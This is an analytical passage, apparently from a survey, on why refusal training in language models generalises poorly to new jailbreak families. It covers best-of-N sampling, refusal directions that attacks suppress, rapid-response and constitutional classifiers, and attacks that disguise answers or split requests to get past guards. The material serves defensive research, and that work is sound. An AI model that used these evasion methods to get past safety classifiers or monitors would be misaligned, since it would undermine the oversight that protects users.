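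Reducing the number of dimensions can change which of two test prompts is closer to a training prompt. Suppose the training prompt is at (0, 0) and the test prompts are at (3, 0) and (1, 4). Their distances from the training prompt are 3 and about 4.1, so the first is closer. If the reduction keeps only the first coordinate, the distances become 3 and 1, and the second is closer. Methods that keep the directions with the most variation may preserve differences in topic but lose a subtler difference that matters for refusal.

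Distance also doesn't measure direction. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) shows this with model responses instead of prompts. On one dataset, ranking responses by closeness to a reference point for safe responses gave an AUC of 0.36 to 0.39, depending on the encoder, which means unsafe responses tended to be closer to the "safe" point. With the same encoders, the direction between the averages of the two groups gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.80, so the embeddings contained information about safety that the distance did not capture.

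Prompts that are close in embedding space can still differ in meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), most apparently successful rewordings found with similarity thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95 failed a stricter check for equivalence. The Olmo 3 experiments showed that training on near neighbours can also fail to teach the task.

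The hardest problem is separating the effects of topic and technique on distance. Two prompts may be close because both use role play or because both concern fraud. Wang chose training prompts with many close neighbours, so the nearest test prompts may largely have shared their technique. If refusal falls with distance, the model may have learned to recognise a technique instead of a region of meaning. *The Evaluation Game* found that linear operations on embeddings approximate its prompt transformations well, which suggests that changing the technique can move many prompts in a predictable way.

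Alarming words can also trigger refusals by themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of prompts that the study describes as equivalent in meaning. If distant prompts contain fewer such words, refusal rates will fall with distance even if the difference in wording is the cause.

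Some prompts are harder for any safety-trained model. Long, elaborate jailbreaks may be both further from the training examples and better disguised. The model would then refuse them less often even if it had trained on equally distant examples.

### Separating distance from attack family

Researchers could remove much of this confounding by keeping the test prompts fixed and changing the training set. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on a set $A$ of jailbreaks and another copy on a set $B$ of the same size. For a test prompt $x$, let $R_A(x)$ be the first copy's refusal rate and $d_A(x)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest prompt in $A$. Let $F_A(x)$ be 1 if $A$ contains the attack family of $x$, and 0 otherwise. With the same quantities for $B$, they could fit

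$$R_A(x) - R_B(x) = \beta\,[d_B(x) - d_A(x)] + \gamma\,[F_A(x) - F_B(x)] + \text{error}.$$

The difficulty, length and topic of $x$ are the same for both copies, so their effects largely cancel in the subtraction. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much refusal improves when the training examples are closer, and $\gamma$ measures how much it improves when they use the same technique.

Estimating both requires training sets with close examples that use a different technique and distant examples that use the same one. Suppose researchers test the Harry Potter chatbot with the prompt "Pretend you are a bookseller. Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" The training examples could include the following, although the researchers would have to measure the distances.

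| | Probably close | Probably distant |
|---|---|---|
| **Role play** | "Pretend you are a librarian. Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" | "You are a ship's cook. Between two recipes for fish stew, recall who invented Hogwarts." |
| **Other technique** | "Complete the bookseller's label: The Harry Potter books, written by" | A rhyming riddle whose answer is the creator of a famous boy wizard |

The test prompts should be a random sample of each family rather than a collection of attacks known to succeed. Including harmless role-play prompts would show whether a copy had simply learned to refuse role play. Repeating the analysis with several encoders would show whether the estimate of $\beta$ depends on the encoder. If $\gamma$ were large and $\beta$ close to zero, the fall in refusal with distance would mostly reflect which attack families the model had trained on.

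## Models that can refuse an unfamiliar attack but often do not

A model may fail on an unfamiliar attack because training taught it nothing that applies, or because it learned something relevant and didn't use it. The first problem calls for new training examples, but developers might fix the second just by training differently on the examples they already have.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* that refusal-trained models already have much of the knowledge they need to refuse unfamiliar attacks. Their evidence is that these models look far safer when researchers sample many answers and keep the best one.

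### Keeping the best of many answers

The team started from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had no post-training, so they could choose all the safety data. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

They then tried four attacks that were out of distribution relative to this data. Jailbreak Chat uses popular jailbreak templates from the web, and Self Cipher uses role play in which the conversation is supposedly in code. The third attack puts the request in the past tense, and the fourth puts it in a persuasive, often fictional, setting. They first took a single answer from each model with no randomness. They then sampled N answers at a high randomness setting and in effect counted an attack as successful only if all N were unsafe. The table shows success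 rates in percent, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard 3.

| Model and answers | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher | Past tense | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, single answer | 45.5 | 58.0 | 50.0 | 92.0 |
| 8B, best of 8 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 64.0 |
| 8B, best of 64 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| 70B, single answer | 70.0 | 94.5 | 40.0 | 72.0 |
| 70B, best of 8 | 37.0 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 |
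| 70B, best of 128 | 13.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

Plain harmful requests succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, even when the model gave only one answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have "sufficient safety-related latent knowledge" for the unfamiliar attacks, but that refusal training doesn't elicit it consistently.

### Knowledge or a chance of refusing?

Suppose a model refuses a certain jailbreak with probability $q$, independently each time. Then

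$$P(\text{best of } N \text{ is safe}) = 1-(1-q)^N, \qquad P(\text{attacker succeeds within } N \text{ tries}) = 1-q^N.$$

If each answer has a probability $q = 0.3$ of being safe and the model gives $N = 8$ answers, the best one is safe 94% of the time, but an attacker who needs only one unsafe answer succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The same model therefore looks very safe or completely unsafe depending on who picks the answer. The past-tense study let the attacker pick from 20 attempts per request. To pick the safe answer instead, a developer would need a way to recognise it, such as a guard model, and the system's safety would then depend on the guard.

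A falling success rate also doesn't show that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused 10% of all prompts at random would refuse at least once in 64 samples 99.9% of the time. A better test would put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates. A model that refused 30% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones would have to be detecting something about the harm, but if it refused 30% of both, best-of-N would have measured only a general tendency to refuse. The study doesn't report this comparison, or one with a model that had no refusal training.

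Some of the safe answers may not be refusals, because an answer that misses the point of the request also counts as safe. The chance of a judging error also grows with the number of answers. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of mistaking each unsafe answer for a safe one, it would have a 73% chance of making at least one such mistake across 64 unsafe answers.

The smaller model's chance of giving a safe answer varied between prompts. Persuasion succeeded 64% of the time with the best of 8 answers. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, that chance would be 5.4%, and persuasion would succeed about 3% of the time with the best of 64. The measured rate was 32%, or 16 of 50 prompts. A prompt with even a 5% chance of a safe answer would produce 64 unsafe ones in a row only about 4% of the time, so most of those 16 must have had a lower chance. Best-of-N gives little sign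 of unused knowledge on these prompts. On many of the others, the model could give a safe answer, though it is unclear why it sometimes did.

### The argument from shortcuts

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues turn to *domain adaptation*, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. They use an informal version of a classic bound:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

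Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, in this case the attack success rate, $d$ measures how differently the model represents the training and test inputs, and $\lambda$ is the error that no model of this type could avoid. Refusal training makes $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ small, but the researchers argue that it leaves $d$ large, because a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial shortcuts in the training requests.

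The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of the model's activations. Plain harmful requests form a group separate from helpful instructions, but the unfamiliar attacks overlap with the helpful instructions. Latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR) are training methods that act directly on activations. In models trained with either method, all the attacks are separate from the helpful instructions.

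This supports the argument less than it may seem to. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so a large $d$ permits many failures without making them likely. The LAT and RR models also started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training. Without either method, Jailbreak Chat succeeded on that model only 2% of the time and Self Cipher never did, so some of the separation may come from Meta's training.

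The plots are also hard to reconcile with the claim about latent knowledge. If the model represents an attack just like a helpful instruction, it is unclear what knowledge it is failing to use. However, the plots show only the two directions with the most variation, and a signal of harm may lie in another direction.

The effect of adding data is better evidence for shortcuts. The team also trained the models on a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. Compared with training on this set, training on the larger one made the 8B model safer on plain harmful requests and on the past tense, but less safe on the other three attacks. The success rate of Jailbreak Chat rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. Refusing more plain requests evidently doesn't make a model's refusals more general, although the larger set also contained a higher share of ordinary requests, which may have made the model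 more compliant.

### Training on explicit safety reasoning

Wang and colleagues then trained models to reason about a request before answering it. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines to think in steps, assess the safety of its own reasoning, and base its final answer on that assessment. They kept only responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then fine-tuned the Llama models to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone, without the guidelines.

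With single answers, the average success rate of the four attacks fell from 61% to 16% for the 8B model and from 69% to 15% for the 70B model. Self Cipher stopped working entirely, but persuasion still succeeded 44% of the time against the 8B model and 38% against the 70B model.

Both kinds of training drew on the same harmful requests, so the attacks were about equally far from the training prompts in each case. That distance therefore can't fully explain why the original models failed. The new training may have only elicited what the models already knew, or GPT-4o's reasoning may have taught them something new. Having each model write its own reasoning would help separate the two possibilities.

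A test with PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, gives more direct evidence of unused ability. PAIR succeeded on the reasoning-trained 70B model for 58% of requests. Adding an instruction to watch for harm even in fictional situations reduced this to 4%, with no change to the model's weights. The same instruction reduced PAIR's success rate on the ordinary refusal-trained model only from 94% to 84%. But the study doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so the instruction may have made the reasoning-trained model refuse harmless fiction too.

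In a comparison on the smaller dataset, training on reasoning without the self-assessment barely helped against Jailbreak Chat, which succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding the self-assessment lowered this to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to follow from the assessment lowered it to 4.5%. In one transcript, a model without that last requirement gave its draft the lowest possible safety score and then sent it anyway.

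### Jailbreaks that a model processes like safe requests

That transcript shows a model recognising harm and complying anyway. Other jailbreaks may prevent the model from recognising the harm. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which has happened.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built a very small model (about three million parameters) that applied operations to strings of symbols. They labelled some combinations of operation and string as unsafe and trained the model to output a "null" symbol for those. Two of the twelve operation symbols never appeared in this safety training, but each stood for the same operation as one of the other ten.

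After safety training, the model almost always output the null symbol on ordinary unsafe inputs. When an unsafe input included one of the two missing symbols, the model carried out the operations with 92–100% accuracy, depending on the training method. It had learned what the symbols did and how to refuse equivalent inputs, but it did not combine the two. This would be like the Harry Potter chatbot knowing that "author" and "writer" mean the same thing but declining only questions that contain "author".

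Jain and colleagues traced this to how safety training had changed the weights. Let $W$ be a layer's weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change. The change strongly affected the activations of unsafe inputs and barely affected those of safe ones. Successful jailbreaks also largely escaped it, and their activations ended up closer to the average for safe inputs. To test whether $\Delta W$ really caused the refusals, the team ran the model with weights

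$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with the weakest of the three methods more robust to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

Similar clusters of safe and unsafe requests appear in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the evidence about jailbreaks comes mainly from the tiny model. A larger model may be better at linking symbols with the same function, as GPT-4's refusals in Italian suggest. The comparison also includes only jailbreaks that worked. A model about to comply will probably have activations like those for other requests it complies with, whether or not it detected the harm earlier.

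### A refusal signal that attacks suppress

Work on larger models has focused on the refusal direction, an idea from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The multilingual tests showed that removing this direction leads models to comply with harmful requests.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, examined whether jailbreaks do the same thing as removing the refusal direction. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with four attacks, ranging from strings of odd characters to human-written templates. For each attack, they computed the average change in activations between the original requests and their successful jailbreak versions. In all three models, this change pointed away from the refusal direction far more than expected by chance.

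They then restored the signal. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the activations $h$ on a jailbreak with

$$h' = h - \hat r(\hat r \cdot h) + \bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average component along $\hat r$ for the same requests without the attack. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply. This shows that a normal refusal signal is enough to block these jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence that the attacks work only by suppressing the signal, because adding the same direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. A jailbreak that worked in some other way might be blocked too.

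Yu and colleagues used the finding to design a training method that removes the refusal direction from some of the harmful training examples, so the model has to learn to refuse them without it. On Llama 3, ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered PAIR's success rate only from 29.9% to 29.1%, while the new method lowered it to 11.5%. Here, too, a change of method made the model safer without any new harmful requests. The model still complied with 97.6% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests in XSTest. Some of the attacks that still succeeded pushed the model to answer in another language or in slang.

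*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes most current models as *fail-open*, because suppressing one direction is enough to disable refusal even if other directions are also involved. A *fail-closed* model would keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism failed.

In each round of their method, they find a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, then fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction and all the earlier ones removed. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each training round removed only the latest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. Removing its ten directions raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Several of these directions could trigger refusal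 when added on their own, so a model can have many refusal directions that are not independent.

Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with the fail-closed method and 2.1% with LAT. The difference was not statistically significant, but the fail-closed models complied with more harmless requests. The ten directions may not all matter in practice, since the last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts. The researchers suspect that later rounds taught the model some form of refusal that a single direction can't capture.

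### Recognizing harm without refusing

None of these experiments separates recognizing harm from refusing, because a direction computed from harmful prompts that a model refuses and harmless ones that it answers could represent either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the standard text that a chat system adds between the instruction and the answer.

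Harmful requests that the model wrongly answered still resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but at the later position they resembled harmless requests that the model answered. This suggests that the earlier position carries information about harm and the later one about the decision to refuse.

To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations on a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects whether the model classifies a request as harmful. The second is harder to interpret because, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness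 and Refusal Separately*, answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly prompt the model to produce words typical of refusals. "No" could be one of those words, in which case the direction would favour it whether or not the model had classified the request as harmful.

A model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful can persist even when a jailbreak succeeds. A classifier based on this signal in Qwen2 was right on 75% of the persuasive prompts that had worked against the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation they use for each token, found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at an intermediate layer but still received a harmful answer. The models that detected harm in low-resource languages without refusing are another example.

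Where does the recognition come from? Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models of up to 27 billion parameters before and after post-training. Each layer of these models has an *attention* module, which brings in information from other tokens, and an *MLP*, which processes each token separately. Both add an update to the activation $h$. To measure how far an activation favours refusal, the team converted it into scores $z$ for possible next tokens and computed

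$$R(h) = \log\sum_{i \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_i(h)} \;-\; \log\sum_{j \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_j(h)},$$

where the sums run over words typical of refusing and of complying. If the refusal words together are eight times as likely as the compliance words, the score is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. The change in $R$ when a module adds its update shows how much that module pushes towards refusal.

Probes could already detect harm in the models' activations before post-training, and they did not systematically improve afterwards. But in all 18 models, post-training made the MLPs push harder towards refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of that push before post-training and 64% after it. Altering the attention updates shifted the refusal score, and restoring the later MLP updates to their original values undid much of the shift. So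 the MLPs seem to turn recognition of harm into refusal.

If this is right, safety training mostly links refusal to an existing ability to recognise harm, which would help explain why so few safety examples can have such broad effects. It would also explain why the link can fail on an unfamiliar prompt even when the model still recognises the harm. In six reasoning models, harm remained detectable during reasoning, but the push towards refusal was weak until just before the answer began.

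Some jailbreaks also weaken the model's recognition that a request is harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three attacks. Role-play templates suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR suppressed only the harm signal, and an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks suppressed both. The PAIR result conflicts with Yu and colleagues and with Coalson and Hong, who found that PAIR weakens the refusal direction. The studies used different layers and positions in the prompt, so it is not yet clear which attacks block which signal. *HARC* also found that, under role play and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model had started writing its harmful answer, but by then it had already committed to complying.

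Their training method, HARC, links the two signals so that either one should trigger refusal. It should help less against an attack that leaves no trace of harm for it to amplify, and it did. On Llama 3.1, HARC cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but the programming attack's success rate only from 35% to 29%. Combining HARC with preference training on additional safety data lowered the programming attack's rate to 6%, but the model then refused 20% of harmless requests in one test of over-refusal, up from 8%.

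## Blocking variants of an attack after seeing one example

A developer can watch for jailbreaks that succeed and quickly train a defence against each one, instead of trying to make a model refuse every possible jailbreak in advance. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that measures how well this works. The researchers give a defence as little as one example of an attack, then test it on the same attack with other harmful requests and on a variant of the attack. The test on variants is therefore directly relevant to functional novelty.

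### Six attacks and their variants

The benchmark has six attack strategies and three sets of attacks. The defences learn from one set, then are tested on a second set that uses the same strategies and a third that uses variants of them. Each set uses 100 requests from AdvBench, and no request appears in more than one set. A defence therefore can't succeed just by memorizing requests, although AdvBench is so repetitive that some test requests probably resemble training requests. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each screened by the guard model Llama Guard 2.

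Peng and colleagues use "out of distribution" to mean unseen variants of an attack strategy that the defence has already been exposed to. Some of these variants differ from their originals much more than others do.

| Original strategy | What the variant changes |
|---|---|
| A second model keeps revising the request | Also disguises sensitive words |
| The request sits inside a table or program to complete | Puts it inside a paragraph instead |
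| An instruction to relax the rules | Adds another instruction of this kind |
| A long series of examples of compliance | Adds more examples |
| A conversation that escalates gradually | Also encodes the user's messages |
| A request in one of two codes | Uses a third code |

The fourth variant is hardly new, since it is the same attack made longer. The last one looks the most novel on the surface. A code that moves each letter three places along the alphabet turns "book" into "errn", while Morse code turns it into "-... --- --- -.-". The two results share no characters, but a guard that learned to block all encoded text would stop both.

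Some variants also use techniques similar to those in other strategies in the benchmark. The original version of the second strategy disguises words in much the same way as the first variant, and the fifth variant's encoding resembles the sixth strategy. The defences learned from all six strategies together, so the variants partly recombine techniques that were in the examples the defences learned from.

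### Five defences compared

One example is very little to learn from, so the team used Llama 3.1 70B to generate about 1,000 similar jailbreaks per strategy. Llama summarized how the observed jailbreak worked, then wrote a new prompt that used the same strategy for a different harmful request. All five defences used these generated jailbreaks along with harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table shows how much each defence reduced the attack success rate after one observed example per strategy, averaged over the three models.

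| Defence | How it uses the examples | Observed strategies | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains Llama Guard 2 on them | 99.6% reduction | 93.6% reduction |
| Pattern matching | Blocks prompts that match text patterns written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 93% reduction | Much weaker than on observed strategies |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on prompt embeddings | Some reduction | Much weaker than on observed strategies |
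| Few-shot guard | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five most similar examples | Some reduction | Smaller loss |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder, written by Claude, to the user's prompt | Some reduction | Sometimes better than on observed strategies |

The fine-tuned guard was the best defence on both tests, but observed strategies still succeeded at 0.4% of their original rate and variants at 6.4%, a fraction 16 times as large.

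All five defences made the system refuse more harmless WildChat prompts, by margins that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The fine-tuned guard increased refusals the least, partly because they reset its threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They also note that the guard may have learned what WildChat prompts look like, since it trained on some of them. A harder test would include harmless prompts in the style of the attacks, such as a recipe in Morse code.

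### Embeddings as a basis for generalization

The embedding classifier turns each prompt $x$ into an embedding and computes

$$p(\text{attack} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot \text{Enc}(x) + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but leaves the encoder unchanged. If a variant moves a prompt's embedding across the boundary, the classifier misses the attack. The encoder was a small general-purpose one, and it probably doesn't place different codes for the same text close together.

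The few-shot guard used the same encoder to find similar examples, but its performance dropped less on the variants. So the encoder could still retrieve useful examples for some prompts that a fixed boundary in its embedding space would have misclassified. The Olmo 3 search for duplicates also used embeddings only to find candidates.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of embeddings. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on safety data, while the embedding classifier learned about attacks only from these examples. A larger encoder, or one trained to group prompts by intent, might do better. Pattern matching also did much worse on the variants, which is less surprising because the method depends directly on wording.

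### More look-alikes or better ones?

The number of look-alikes mattered most. Averaged over both test sets, attacks on the system with the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time with one observed example per strategy and no look-alikes, and about 1.3% of the time with the full number of look-alikes. The team repeated the observed example in the version without look-alikes to make the training sets the same size, so the improvement came from variety and not simply from more training. Look-alikes roughly halved the attack success rate against pattern matching and the embedding classifier, but barely helped the defence prompt.

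The strength of the model that wrote the look-alikes mattered less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The other defences hardly benefited from stronger models.

Many of the look-alikes were also poor copies. In one published example, the harmful request became a request for help making a community emergency warning device. Labelling such a prompt as an attack could teach a guard to block the attack's style whatever the prompt's purpose.

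### Guards that keep adapting

Rapid response requires someone to notice the attack, and Peng and colleagues assume that developers can detect harmful answers after the model has given them. A detector that nobody updates will gradually miss more attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

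Retraining the detector every week on its own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This works only if attacks change slowly enough for the current detector to recognise most new ones. The dataset may make new attacks look easier to recognise than they are, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates combined with different harmful requests.

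For attacks that are too new for this method, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests what a prompt does. When an answer is harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others and checks whether a model answers those too. At a false positive rate of 1%, this monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor caught some new attacks that the detector missed. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a related system that stores the jailbreaks it detects and trains the protected model to refuse them.

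The most realistic evidence comes from a commercial guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates it. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which language models expand into about 4,000 training examples. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

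The next table shows the guard's accuracy on six threats that it met one after another. Accuracy here is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and $R$ the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. The scores are multiplied by 100.

| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
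| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats helped the guard only a little with the next one, but training on the threat itself helped greatly. It also helped with other versions of the same technique. The guard's scores rose from between 71 and 82 to between 92 and 97 on published classical-Chinese, role-play and symbolic attacks that it had not trained on. The transfer to variants in RapidResponseBench was similar.

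Ming and colleagues also included harmless prompts in the training data, in the same style as the attacks or on the same subject, to keep the guard from blocking a whole style of prompt. The original guard flagged 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but also 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update on role play, it flagged 97.7% and 1.7%. The original guard apparently treated role play itself as suspicious, which a test with only harmful prompts would not have revealed.

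From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a low-resource language because the models that generate training examples write poorly in such languages. Two of the six threats in the table read like ordinary text, and another defence, which adapts only when a novelty detector fires, never adapted to them.

Results on new attack families vary widely. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that a defence trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when its training also included two kinds of jailbreak. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one guard let through 3% of attacks from one family and 19% from another, although the two families had very different numbers of attempts. Every guard model in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025)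 was at least 6.5 percentage points less accurate on new prompts than on public benchmarks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also generate attacks before anyone has used them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. A language model writes harmful and harmless examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow. The team then translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. One classifier trained on this data screens prompts, and another checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

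Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts to get information about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques and text transformations missing from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them by itself and 95% with the classifiers, which raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. The result may be slightly optimistic because the team chose the blocking thresholds that worked best on its jailbreak dataset, which seems to include these attempts. But some of the attempts were designed specifically to get around classifiers.

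The output classifier did better on this "out-of-distribution" set than on familiar attacks. The paper points out that only the prompts were new. An unusual prompt can produce an ordinary harmful answer, which is well within the output classifier's training distribution. The unfamiliar jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious.

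People looking for weaknesses provide a different test because they can invent attacks that the developers never considered. They spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype without finding a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on most questions in a domain. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

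*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing found two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. One spread a harmful request across a longer text, and the other had the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only to a reader who knew the prompt, which the output classifier didn't see. More training examples could not have supplied that missing information, so the newer system judges the answer and the prompt together.

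For the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The first generation had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The newer system is probably more robust, but the counts are too small to estimate by how much. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

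Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe on about 7,000 conversations from people whose attempts they had never used to train a classifier. The probe used activations from all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers and missed about 1.4% of the attacks. The test didn't hold out techniques, so many of these attacks may have used methods already in the training data.

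## Whether new attack families reuse old techniques

A guard trained on one version of an attack often blocks other versions of it. New attack families should be harder to block, unless they reuse familiar techniques. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques from earlier ones. If so, a prompt can look new even though safety training could have covered most of its techniques in advance.

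### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

The team started from 32 papers on attacks, dated November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and extracted 16,901 *skills*, the techniques that turned one into the other. One such skill, presenting a request as academic research, appears in attacks that otherwise work quite differently.

The team compressed these skills into a dictionary of about 397 *primitives*, and language models wrote a readable description of each. The team built the dictionary only from attacks before 15 August 2024 and tested it on later ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports a compression of about 35-fold, but dividing all 16,901 skills by 397 gives nearly 43. The reported figure probably counts only the skills from before the cut-off, which would mean about 13,900 came from before it and 3,000 from after.

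Dictionaries like this rely on *sparse coding*, which describes each vector as a weighted sum of a few items from a list. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of skill $i$, $D$ a matrix whose columns are the primitives, and $z_i$ the weights for skill $i$. The standard objective is

$$\min_{D,\,z}\; \sum_i \left( \|x_i - D z_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z_i\|_1 \right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. To explain a new skill, researchers keep $D$ fixed and solve only for the new weights.

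In the Harry Potter chatbot example, suppose the dictionary has three primitives (role play, verse and flattery) that point along three separate axes. In a new attack, the user asks the chatbot to be a medieval bard and sing of whoever first wrote about Hogwarts. Suppose the embedding of this skill is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Using these numbers as weights gives no error but a penalty of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. The weights (0.7, 0.5, 0) give an error of 0.03 and a penalty of 0.24, for a total of 0.27, which is the lowest possible. The attack is therefore represented as role play plus verse, without the trace of flattery. It counts as a recombination even if no earlier attack involved a bard.

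### How well old skills explained later attacks

On average, five to seven primitives were enough to reconstruct a skill from the later attacks. The team also scored how well the chosen primitives explained each new skill. This score rose as the team built the dictionary from more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. The maximum is probably 5, which would make this a high score. On the project's website, the team calls this levelling-off "the core evidence" for the hypothesis.

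If later attacks contained nothing new, the score should approach its maximum. The remaining gap is ambiguous evidence. It may come from details lost in compression or from a scorer that rarely gives full marks, but it would also appear if every new attack added a similar small amount of new material.

The test period was also short, covering about three months of attacks, compared with more than 20 months before the cut-off. Techniques that took longer to emerge had little chance to appear, so the result doesn't settle whether the attacks of 2026 would decompose as well into older techniques.

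### Training on combinations of skills

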